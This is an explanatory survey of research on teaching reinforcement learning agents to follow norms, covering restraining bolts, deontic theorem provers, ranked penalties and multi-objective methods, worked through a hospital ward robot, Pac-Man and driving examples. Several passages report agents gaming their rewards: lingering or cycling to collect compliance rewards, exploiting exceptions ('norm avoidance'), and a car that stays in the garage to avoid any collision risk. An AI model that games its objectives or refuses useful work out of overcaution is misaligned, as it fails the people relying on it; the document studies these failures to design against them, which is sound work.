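The bolt has its own sensors, so engineers can attach it to a robot that somebody else designed. One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party but cannot tell the guests apart. The bolt can require one drink and one snack per guest, and no alcohol for minors, because it has access to each guest's identity, age and previous servings. The bolt gives the robot only the stages and the rewards.

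De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this is enough for learning an optimal policy, but they assume that the bolt's hidden facts don't help predict what happens next once the robot's own state and the stages are known. The ward alarm breaks this assumption. If only the bolt can detect the alarm, the robot cannot know in advance whether it is allowed to enter a bay. The alarm therefore has to be part of the robot's own state.

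They tested the bolt in simulation on the party task, the video game Breakout, and a children's game in which a small robot visits coloured squares in a given order. Training took between three minutes and an hour, and the time limits were long enough that the learner always found a policy that followed the rule. Each run ended as soon as the robot satisfied the formula, so the robot could collect the bolt's reward only once.

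A prohibition works differently, because the robot satisfies G ¬v from the first step until it breaks the rule. Suppose the ward robot earns r for every step on which it complies, with γ = 0.9. If it drives up and down the corridor forever, it collects a discounted total of 10r. If it takes the fourteen-move detour and the run ends with the delivery, it collects 7.71r plus 0.254 for the medicine. Once r exceeds 0.11, the robot does better by never delivering. If r is below 0.07, it does better by cutting through the bay, assuming it loses r only for the one step it spends there, so only values between 0.07 and 0.11 work.

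*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses a smaller merchant game to show that sometimes no reward for compliance works. The merchant earns 50 for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it brings to market, but a norm forbids extracting wood. It starts in a dangerous area with bandits, where it can fight its way out or keep trying and failing to escape. After 15 failed attempts, the run ends with a penalty of 50. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 to make the merchant obey the norm. It must also stay below 60.0, or the merchant will remain among the bandits to collect the reward. In the paper's experiments, learners did get stuck in cycles to prolong their runs. Changing γ might help, but engineers may already have tuned it for the main task.

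### Penalizing breaches

In the same paper, Neufeld and colleagues propose fixing this by writing formulas that describe breaches and attaching penalties to them. A robot that breaks no norm then receives nothing from the bolt and has no reason to linger. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily leads to a sanction.

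The *violation condition* for a norm is a formula that becomes true exactly when the robot breaks the norm. The table gives the general form of this condition for three types of duty, where q triggers the duty, p fulfils it and d is the deadline.

| Duty | Violation condition | Ward example | Its violation condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate: p whenever q | F(q ∧ ¬p) | Leave at once after a wrongful entry | F(v ∧ ¬out) |
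| Maintained: p from q until d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | Make no noise from a nurse's order until morning | F(order ∧ (¬morning U noise)) |
| Deadline: p at some point after q and before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | Report a wrongful entry before reaching the bed | F(v ∧ (¬report U b)) |

Under the definition of U, noise on the first step of the morning is still a breach, and a report sent on the step when the robot reaches the bed is too late. If the deadline never arrives, there is no breach. A robot that must send a report could therefore avoid the penalty by never going to the bed, though it would also lose the reward for delivery. A deadline that the robot cannot postpone, such as the end of a shift, would be safer.

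A permission adds a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking a ban. If the ban is the pair (F c, −1), the permission to enter during an alarm is (F(c ∧ a), +1), and the two cancel out if the robot enters while an alarm is sounding. Overlapping permissions can outweigh the penalty. If a second permission added another +1 for entering when a nurse called, a robot that entered during both an alarm and a call would receive a net reward of 1. The engineer can avoid this by putting both exceptions into one formula, F(c ∧ (a ∨ call)).

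The program must also reset the automata after a breach. A formula that begins with F stays true once the run has satisfied it, so without a reset, the robot would be penalized 1 at every step after a single entry, even once it had left, and a second entry would add no further penalty. After a breach of an immediate or deadline duty, the program returns the automaton to its starting stage. For a maintained duty, it returns the automaton to the stage just before the breach, because the duty still applies. For example, a robot ordered to be quiet until morning must still be quiet after making a noise at midnight.

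Suppose the ward robot loses 1 point for each step in a closed bay, 2 each time it fails to leave at once and 2 for a missed report, and earns 1 for the delivery. It enters the wrong bay on its fifth step, while no alarm is sounding.

| Step | What the robot does | Ban | Duty to leave | Duty to report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | In the bay, drives further in | Broken, −1 | Broken, −2 | Now due | −3 |
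| 6 | Still in the bay, drives out | Broken, −1 | Fulfilled | Still due | −1 |
| 7 | In the corridor, sends a report | Kept | Does not apply | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 12 | At the bed with the medicine | Kept | Does not apply | Nothing due | +1 |

Without discounting, the total is −3. If the robot had driven out on step 5, the total would have been 0. If it had never sent the report, it would have lost another 2 on reaching the bed, for a total of −5. If an alarm had been sounding, the refunds would have cancelled the penalties for being in the bay, the other two duties would not have arisen, and the total would have been 1. The single formula would have treated the three runs without an alarm as equally bad.

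These norms require little extra memory. An immediate duty depends only on the current state and action, so its automaton stores nothing after each reset. The duty to report has two stages, "nothing due" and "report due", which doubles the number of Q-values.

Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms. Under the rules about bandits, it handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second, which neither single formula had made it do. The reset was essential because otherwise the first breach would have removed any reason to avoid the second area. In another test, the merchant was allowed to extract wood only when it had none, and it did so exactly once. In the third test, it had to reach the market before sunset, and it took a shorter and less profitable route. Neufeld and colleagues chose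 the penalties by trial and error and reported one final path per set of norms, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Judging actions with a theorem prover

A restraining bolt needs a formula for every kind of breach, and these formulas become hard to write when many definitions and exceptions interact. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. At every training step, the prover takes the norms and the facts about the current state and tries to prove that the robot's action is forbidden. If it succeeds, the learner receives a penalty, which it tracks separately from the task reward.

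On the ward, an engineer could write that a front wheel past the rail counts as being in the bay, that being in a closed bay counts as intruding, and that intruding is forbidden. The prover would combine these rules in each new situation. The hospital could later add a definition without rewriting the others. This approach takes more computing time than a bolt, since the prover runs throughout training, whereas a bolt only looks up the next stage in a table.

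The prover still has trouble with some contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the robot must stop for a patient in the corridor and, if it does not stop, must at least steer around her. It can take only one action at a time, so the duty to stop implies that every other action is forbidden. This overrides the duty to steer, and the learner gets the same penalty for steering around the patient as for driving into her. The duty to leave a bay is easier to handle because it arises after the robot has entered, when the state already includes its position. The duty to report by a deadline is harder because the prover evaluates one step at a time, so an engineer would have to add "report due" to the state.

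When two norms conflict and one overrides the other, the robot gets no penalty for breaking the weaker one. Neufeld considers this right for a driver who speeds because their child is dying, but less so for an agent whose own earlier choices caused the conflict. In experiments with variants of Pac-Man, the method greatly reduced forbidden actions but did not eliminate them.

### Improving a policy that already complies

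Both designs let the robot break norms during training and learn from the penalties. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start with a policy that complies and improve it step by step. Their motivating example is a home-care robot that could do its tasks in whatever order is quickest, but people expect breakfast to follow the shower and medication to follow breakfast, except on fasting days. A single reward that balances all this is hard to design, so they keep the norm separate from the reward.

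Their norms are limits on probabilities. For the ward, one might be "with probability at least 0.85, the robot reaches the bed without first entering a closed bay wrongly". The algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. If even this policy falls short, no policy complies.
2. It goes to one state and calculates, for each action there, the probability of satisfying the formula if the robot takes that action and then follows the current policy.
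3. It discards the actions whose probability is below the limit and picks the one with the highest expected reward from the rest.
4. It adopts this action if it improves on the current one, then moves to the next state, until a full round brings no change.

Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the policy complies throughout and ends at a local optimum, where no permitted change in a single state would increase the reward. But the algorithm as written checks the limit only from the state where it changes the action. Suppose the ward robot reaches a junction without a wrongful entry 90% of the time, and its current route from there always succeeds. A faster route from the junction succeeds 86% of the time, which passes the check because the limit is 85%. With that route, the whole trip succeeds only 0.9 × 0.86 = 77% of the time, which is below the limit. Shields with a threshold for each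 action have the same problem.

A limit of this kind also treats all breaches alike. Once the robot has entered wrongly, the trip counts toward the 15% that may fail, whether or not the robot leaves and reports. The method also requires the probabilities of all transitions, which a robot on a new ward would first have to learn.

The experiments used two models, with four and six states, small enough for a program to find the best policy by trying every possible policy. On the four-state model, the algorithm found the best policy for both norms tested. On the six-state model, it got stuck at a local optimum. Choosing some actions at random helped it escape, but with the harder norm it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

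### Arguing about exceptions

On a real ward, the hospital, patients and regulators may disagree about which exceptions to allow. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) includes such disagreements in training. In its system, π-NoCCHIO, each party has a model containing its arguments for and against applying a norm, and a record of which arguments defeat which others.

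Suppose the robot is in a closed bay during an alarm. The hospital's model contains the argument "an alarm is sounding", which attacks the ban. The patients' model contains "a nurse is already inside", which attacks the hospital's argument. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a nurse is inside, her presence defeats the alarm argument, so the ban applies and the robot has violated it. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties can decide between them. If the conflict remains unresolved, the norm does not apply, so the robot has not violated it.

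The learner keeps one table of expected rewards and another of expected violations. In each state, it picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations. After training, it no longer needs the parties' models, so a company can keep its arguments private. Investigators could reconnect the models after an accident to see which norms applied.

Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi on a 10 by 10 grid. The taxi had to pick up a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping on the road when there was parking nearby. After two million steps, or about ten minutes of computing, it earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. It also learned to obey the speed limit when a simulated human operator cancelled an exception. The experiments compared two versions of the system, but did not compare it with a restraining bolt or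 the earlier theorem-prover method.

In one version of the task, the taxi did not lose points for time spent before the pickup. The speed limit did not apply if the taxi was late with a passenger in the evening, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast. It broke no norm and earned the highest possible reward. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it. The refund in a restraining bolt creates the same incentive. If the hospital tested its alarm at a fixed time each day, a ward robot that saved four moves by cutting through the bay would gain by waiting outside for up to three moves until the test began.

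### How most studies specify and test ethics

Small simulated worlds are typical of the field. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024. It found 605 candidates and analysed the relevant ones, whose number it gives as both 62 and 48. The most common way to make a learner behave ethically was to change its reward, which 22 papers did. Eight changed the policy, for example by learning from demonstrations.

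Most of the papers did not state which ethical theory they followed, so the reviewers had to infer it. They classed 12 as based on duties or rules, 11 as based on consequences and 13 as based on the values of human experts, with some overlap. These figures are rough, partly because a paper without explicit rules could count as consequentialist by default. Most papers also did not state who decides what is right.

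Many tests took place in gridworlds, with forbidden squares or with food that agents could share or steal. The reviewers found some of these hard to recognize as tests of ethics because they looked the same as ordinary safety tasks. They classed only two examples as moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Research groups rarely used the same tests, and they usually compared their method with a learner with no ethical component, so the results provide little evidence about which approach works best.

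### Learning from examples instead

A hospital could also record how nurses behave and train the robot to act as they do. Many of the things people expect from one another have never been written down, and an engineer who tries to list them will leave some out. Vishwanath and colleagues add that learning from data can avoid basing a method on its developers' own moral judgements. The robot can also learn local habits, such as how long to wait outside a curtain after asking to come in.

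However, someone has to check that the recordings show good behaviour. A learner may also mistake convenience for duty. Alcaraz objects to one method of inferring obligations from observed behaviour because, if people take the lift to the tenth floor, it may conclude that they are obliged to. Duties that follow a breach are especially hard to learn from recordings because careful people seldom need to fulfil them. If nurses enter a bay wrongly once in 1,000 visits, there is a 61% chance that 500 recorded visits contain no such entry, and so no example of a nurse leaving and reporting it.

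Explicit norms can cover such cases before they occur, and people can inspect them. A patient's representative could read the three lines of the ward policy, object to the exception for alarms, and have it changed before the robot is retrained. With a network trained on recordings, nobody could point to a line that allows the robot to enter. But inspecting the norms shows only what the training was meant to achieve. It was not obvious from the taxi's norms that it would wait for evening, and Alcaraz discovered this by watching it.

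The two approaches can also work together. Another part of Alcaraz's thesis presents an algorithm that learns exceptions from recorded behaviour and displays them as a graph of arguments. The hospital would still write the ban, but it could use the recordings to find exceptions it had overlooked and then decide which to allow.

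## Setting priorities when norms conflict

Suppose the medicine must now arrive within twelve moves. The route through the closed bay takes ten moves and the detour takes fourteen, so the robot must either enter the bay or deliver late. An alarm would excuse entering the bay, but none is sounding. A restraining bolt penalizes each breach, so if the reward for delivery is the same either way, the robot takes the route with the lower total penalty.

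That total depends on the number and probability of violations as well as the importance of each norm. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for a late delivery and 1 point for each step in the bay. If the short route crosses three squares of the bay, its penalty is 3, so the robot takes the detour and arrives late, even though lateness has the larger penalty per violation. If the deadline is then relaxed so that the detour makes the robot late only one time in ten, the expected penalty for lateness falls to 0.2. The hospital would have to raise the lateness penalty above 30 for the robot to choose the short route.

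### Weighing breaches against one another

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes an early method that uses weights set by hand. A simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200) and let no human come to harm (40,000). At every step, the robot may suspend any norm, which adds that norm's weight to its total penalty. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, using a discount factor of 0.99.

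In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 and vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. In another, it finds broken glass, and a person has a 1/8 chance of walking into the room at each step. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000/8 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and damages itself.

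In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever has a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + …, which adds up to 100. The total of 104 is below the penalty of 200 for damaging itself, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass would be 200 and the total 204, so the robot would damage itself instead. The discount factor can therefore affect which norm prevails, even though it has nothing to do with the norms' importance. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

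The program is a planner that needs all the transition probabilities in advance. Its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms that the robot can keep or suspend give 16 combinations at each step, and twenty give more than a million.

### A separate value for each objective

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, one per objective. In an example from *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024), a review of the field from an ethical perspective, a passenger in a self-driving car assigns weights of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. At a speed bump, braking earns rewards of −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on these objectives, for a weighted sum of 1. Accelerating earns 5, −0.2 and −1, for a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake.

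Combining the objectives using fixed weights gives ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. Keeping the objectives separate is useful when nobody knows the right weights, because a program can then calculate the policy that each set of weights leads to.

But some sensible policies are not the best for any weights. Suppose a robot serves two wards, and one policy earns 10 for the first ward and 0 for the second, another earns 0 and 10, and a compromise earns 4 for each. Neither extreme beats the compromise on both wards. But with equal weights each extreme scores 5 and the compromise 4, and with unequal weights one of the extremes scores even more. Alternating daily between the extremes would give each ward 5 on average, but every day one ward would get nothing. Deschamps and colleagues describe the same problem for a delivery company with two clients, either of which might cancel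 its contract if a day's deliveries all went to the other. To get the compromise, an engineer needs a different formula, such as the smaller of the two values, which makes learning more complicated.

A strict ranking of norms avoids this problem. If the number of policies is finite, large enough weights will always select the policy at the top of the ranking.

### How large is large enough?

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, calculate the smallest sufficient weight for a single moral value, such as civility. They define a moral value as a set of norms plus a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The ethical reward is −1 for each broken norm, plus the score of any praiseworthy action. The agent maximizes

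task reward + w × ethical reward

and w has to be large enough that the best policy breaks no norm, earns as much praise as possible, and does the task as well as it can within those limits.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts another agent if one is standing there, or take the slower option of carrying it to a bin. A program first computes the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one weight. Here it contains three policies:

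| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies score the same when 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, which gives w = 7, so a weight of 7.1 is enough. With that weight, a Q-learner settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The multiplier method for constraints instead adjusts its penalty during training until a limit on the average is met.

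Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the norms do not contradict each other, and at least one policy breaks no norm while also earning the maximum praise. The twelve-move delivery fails the last condition because every route breaks a norm. A ward where every route carries a small risk of sliding into the bay fails it too. The method does not address genuine dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good reasons for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. Even if that is true, the hospital still has to decide what its robot should do in such cases.

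*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to several moral values. A later article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, applied it to a self-driving vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement stands for the vehicle's own task. The vehicle's learned behaviour depended on how these values were ordered.

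### Computing penalties for a ranking

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, adapted this method to norms with violation conditions. An engineer ranks the norms and a program finds the penalties:

1. It makes each norm a separate objective, with a reward of −1 whenever the norm's violation condition becomes true.
2. It computes the convex hull.
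3. From the hull, it keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the highest norm. Among these, it keeps those with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking.
4. It solves a linear program for the smallest total penalties that make the remaining policy score higher than every other policy on the hull.

The ward robot takes the bay route if the hospital ranks punctuality first and the detour if it ranks privacy first. The number of squares in the bay no longer affects the choice, because the program adjusts the penalties to the layout.

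Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under these penalties respects the ranking. However, the proof uses discounted counts of violations, and it does not cover a learner that stops before reaching the optimum.

One test of the method used a merchant that collects wood and ore. Its first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market passed through one. With only the duty to avoid danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both duties, it crossed the first dangerous area but avoided another, even though the route through the other area offered more resources.

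The program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The deadline is the more important norm but has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns money by going to the market. Someone who looked only at the penalties would therefore rank the two norms in the wrong order.

Because the program stores separate values for each norm, it can also suspend a norm without recomputing the hull. In one test, the merchant had to leave trees alone for the first 15 steps and was then permitted to take wood if it had none. It passed the first tree and took wood from the second. But the stored values are based on the merchant continuing to follow its old policy, so switching norms this way does not guarantee the best policy under the new ones.

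The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to find the hull. In the worst case, the hull contains one policy for every way of assigning an action to each state. A ward with 100 squares, four actions and two automaton stages has 4^200 such assignments, a 121-digit number. Real hulls are far smaller, but finding the merchant's penalties with two norms and a small map still took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

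### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking also lets even a tiny risk of violating a higher norm outweigh any lower norm. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Because driving always carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, the car stays in the garage and ignores its passenger, even if the risk is one in a billion. A ward robot whose highest norm is never to bump into a patient would likewise stay at its charging station, and the patients would not get their medicine.

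The 2026 paper therefore replaces the strict ranking with a weighted score. For two norms, the score of a policy is

task performance + b² × compliance with the higher norm + b × compliance with the lower norm

Task performance is the average reward divided by the highest possible reward. Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm and 0 if it breaks the norm as often as possible. Engineers choose b and can give two norms the same rank.

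Suppose compliance with the higher norm is weighted by b² and compliance with the lower one by b. Policy A complies 99% with the higher norm and 40% with the lower one, policy B complies 97% and 90%, and both do the task equally well. Compared with B, A gains 0.02b² on the higher norm and loses 0.50b on the lower one, so B scores higher when b is below 25. With b = 10, the two norms contribute 103 points for A and 106 for B. With b = 30, they contribute 903 and 900. As b grows, the result approaches a strict ranking, which favors the policy that complies better with the higher norm, however small the difference.

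The formula also depends on how often the agent can break each norm. In the paper's version of the game Pac-Man, the agent can eat up to four ghosts per game, but it can break the norm "eat a ghost before scoring 100 points" only once. If b = 10 and this norm ranks one place above a ban on eating ghosts, the penalty is 100 for breaking it and 10/4 = 2.5 for each ghost eaten. Breaking the higher norm is then as bad as eating 40 ghosts. Engineers should work out these ratios before choosing b, because the ranking alone doesn't show them.

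A search program uses the score to choose the penalties, not to train the agent. It tries 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains five policies with each set, has each policy play 1,000 games, and keeps the penalties with the highest average score. This avoids computing the hull. For the merchant, the search chose different penalties than the 2025 method did, but both led to the same policy.

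### Pac-Man with six sets of norms

In this version of Pac-Man, eating a power pellet lets the agent eat ghosts for a short time. The agent earns 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The maze has 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange.

The six sets of norms were:

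- *Vegan*: eat no ghosts.
- *Vegetarian*: eat no ghosts, except the blue one.
- *Hungry*: eat a ghost before reaching 100 points.
- *Hungry vegan*: follow both the hungry and the vegan norm, with the hungry norm ranked higher.
- *Hungry vegetarian*: the same, but with permission to eat the blue ghost, which removes the conflict.
- *Hungry vegan with a pause*: follow the hungry vegan norms, and stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

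The pause is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Neufeld and colleagues used two learning algorithms. DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. For each algorithm and set of norms, they trained 20 policies and ran each for 10,000 games. In the table, a missed meal means reaching 100 points without eating a ghost. The figures are averages per game, with DQN first and PPO second.

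| Norms | Training steps (millions) | Missed meals | Forbidden ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 20 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 3.71 / 3.64 (all ghosts) |
| Vegan | 2.5 / 5 | no such norm | 0.009 / 0.005 |
| Vegetarian | 10 / 20 | no such norm | 0.053 / 0.024 |
| Hungry | 20 / 10 | 0.12 / 0.056 | no such norm |
| Hungry vegan | 20 / 20 | 0.41 / 0.036 | 0.093 / 1.03 |
| Hungry vegetarian | 20 / 10 | 0.17 / 0.048 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
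| Hungry vegan with a pause | 20 / 20 | 0.12 / 0.033 | 0.86 / 1.10 |

With DQN, the ban on eating ghosts cut the number eaten from 3.71 to 0.009 per game. The average score fell from 1,490 to 869, but the agent won 93% of games, compared with 84% without norms. The 3.71 ghosts had been worth 742 points, which more than accounts for the drop in score.

DQN and PPO responded differently to the permission to eat blue ghosts. DQN ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than without norms, and scored 1,214. PPO ate only 0.73 and scored 963. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. PPO broke the norm less often, but partly because it also avoided ghosts it was allowed to eat.

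When the norms conflicted, PPO did what the ranking required. It ate about one ghost per game, the minimum for obeying the hungry norm, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN broke the hungry norm in 41% of games. It also averaged fewer than one ghost per ten games, so in about half of all games it must have neither eaten a ghost nor reached 100 points. That breaks neither norm, but it is poor play. Adding the pause reduced DQN's violations of the hungry norm to 12% of games, and both algorithms almost always stopped for a turn after eating a ghost.

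For the hungry vegetarian, raising b reduced missed meals only slightly, but the agent ate considerably more forbidden ghosts.

### What the norms add to training

The training budgets came from preliminary tests of up to 20 million steps, with 12 trials per set of norms. DQN needed 2.5 million steps for the vegan norm, while PPO needed 20 million for the hungry vegan norms. Some of that difference may come from the algorithms, but the budget for PPO alone rose from 5 million to 20 million steps. Norms can therefore add to what an agent has to learn, whereas staged rewards for a task are supposed to make learning easier.

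A norm does not necessarily slow learning. The agents without norms also trained for 20 million steps, but the experiment does not show that they needed that many. A simple ban may make the game easier, because the agent no longer has to learn when to chase a ghost and when to run.

The hungry norm is harder to learn because its penalty comes late. The agent passes up a chance to eat a ghost, collects pellets for a while, and loses points only when its score reaches 100. It has to connect the penalty with the missed chance, whereas the vegan norm penalizes it for eating any ghost.

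Learning from screen images made this problem worse. Agents trained on images with DQN ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game under the vegan norm. Under the hungry norm, they missed 0.14 meals per game but won just 65% of games. Training produced no good policies for the sets that combined the two norms. These agents received the automaton stages as a separate input, and the game supplied correct labels, so a robot that had to recognize breaches from its own camera would face a harder task. Neufeld and colleagues suggest adapting potential-based shaping to provide earlier feedback.

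Finding the penalties requires training many policies. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core. A search with 100 sets of penalties and five policies per set therefore takes about 2,500 core-hours and 10 billion game steps, which is practical only in a simulator.

Agents using two other deep reinforcement learning methods, in which a planner corrects the agent's choices, ate more ghosts under the vegan norm, at 0.06 and 0.19 per game. These methods used fewer training steps, but each step took longer, and they needed an abstract model of the game. One of them roughly matched the restraining bolts under the vegetarian norm.

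### Rewards from established models

All these methods require someone to decide how bad each outcome is. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, propose taking these values from mathematical models that experts in the field already use. They tested the idea with simulated drones on 20 by 20 grids, in five random worlds for each of three tasks. In each world, they compared one reward based on a model with five that a programmer set and tuned by hand.

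In the medical task, a drone brought a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. The model estimates the chance of survival after t minutes as 0.549 × t^(−0.584). The chance drops from 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but only from 29% at three minutes to 24% at four. A fixed penalty per minute does not capture this change in rate, but that did not affect the result because the best policy was to fly the shortest route. The reward based on the survival model did better than the average hand-set reward and equalled the best one.

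In the second task, a drone had to cross a game reserve without disturbing the animals. The reward came from equations that describe how predator and prey populations affect each other. The drone disturbed no wildlife in any of the five worlds with this reward, but it often scared animals away with the hand-set rewards, despite their penalties.

The third task was to drop aid in a disaster area. The model-based reward multiplied predictions of deaths, people affected and damage costs. Its total result beat the average of the hand-set rewards in four of the five worlds, but the best hand-set reward beat it in some worlds.

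The comparison somewhat favours the models, since each test measured success at least partly with the same model that supplied the reward. One programmer also wrote all the hand-set rewards. Even so, the results show that those rewards varied a lot from one attempt to the next, which is a problem if lives depend on them.

Models like these can replace some guesses within a single objective, but they don't rank the objectives. The hospital can use a survival curve to find how much a minute's delay lowers the chance of survival for a patient in cardiac arrest, but the curve doesn't determine how much delay would justify entering another patient's bay. Even in the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues had to assume that deaths, people affected and financial damage were equally important.

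### When one ranking is not enough

The right ranking may also depend on the situation. A hospital might rank privacy above speed on an ordinary round but reverse the order in an emergency. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) describes a planner that can use a different ranking in each context. It computes a policy for each context and combines these policies into one. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a mobile robot.

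Combining the policies without care can trap the robot in a cycle. Suppose punctuality ranks first in the corridor and privacy ranks first in the area around the bay. The corridor's policy sends the robot towards the bay, the other policy sends it back, and the robot never delivers anything. The planner's combined policy rules out such cycles. People must still define the contexts and rank the objectives in each, and the paper acknowledges that these are ethical decisions.

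Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic objection to turning norms into numbers. Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. You did the right thing, but the promise still matters, which is why you feel you should apologize. A single reward records only the balance of the reasons for and against an action. Philosophers usually distinguish between kinds of reasons, so Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that numbers that can always be added up represent them well.

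Keeping a separate value for each norm answers part of this objection. After the twelve-move delivery, the robot's software could report that the robot had entered a closed bay and that the alternative was a late delivery. A contrary-to-duty obligation could also require the robot to notify the patient. But for Knoks and Slavkovik, a full explanation would have to include why a closed curtain is a reason to stay out. The hospital can supply that reason, which the penalties don't contain.

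## Use in road traffic, social navigation and care

Road traffic already has published rules with exceptions and priorities, which a hospital would have to write for its robot. Researchers have used such rules to train cars and ships in simulators and on recorded traffic. A physical robot has also learned to keep to the right among pedestrians.

### Crossing a solid line

German traffic rules generally forbid drivers to cross a solid line but make an exception when something blocks their lane. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues trained a car in the driving simulator CARLA to use this exception. They built 1,000 scenarios, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the car's lane. The car has to go around the object and return to its lane.

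The car has three rules: never collide, never leave the lane, and never leave the road. A ranked *rulebook* puts the first rule on the top level and the other two on the level below. Each level has a weight, and the program multiplies the penalty for breaking a rule by the weights of that rule's level and any level above it. Both weights are 1 in normal driving, but the lower level's weight drops to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle.

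Suppose the car loses one point per metre outside its lane and needs 30 metres to pass the object. It then loses 30 points under the normal weights, but only 3 near an obstacle. It earns 60 points for finishing in the correct lane and 10 for finishing in the wrong one. The permitted breach still carries a small penalty, which a restraining bolt would cancel completely. The penalty for leaving the road also shrinks near an obstacle, although the legal exception covers only crossing the line.

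In the simplest version, the learner controlled steering and acceleration directly, with fixed weights. It could not handle the blocked lanes, and letting the weights change made no clear difference. Performance improved when the learner chose only how far to move sideways and a planner worked out the path, and it improved further when the weights could also change. Bogdoll and colleagues show these results as training curves, without completion rates. No version finished every scenario, and in most failures the car returned to its lane too early.

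The cars without the rulebook were still penalized for breaking any of the three rules, so the experiment tests whether relaxing a rule at the right moment helps, rather than whether having rules helps. The simulator also signalled to the program when an obstacle was near. A real car would need a detector for this, and a false alarm would reduce the penalty for leaving the lane when nothing was in the way.

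### Motorway driving in stages

*Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning* (Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues, 2023) used six-second recordings of German motorway traffic. The learner controlled one simulated car and had to reach a goal up to 100 metres away. The other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react to the learner's car, so the learner alone had to avoid collisions.

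Training followed a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. In one, the learner met at most one other vehicle at first, and later up to 10, 20 and 30. In the other, it drove in full traffic from the start, but the goal was closer at first and was in the learner's lane until the last stage. Peiss and colleagues ran both curricula with and without three traffic rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake unnecessarily, and obey the speed limit. The learner received each rule's robustness score as an input and as part of its reward.

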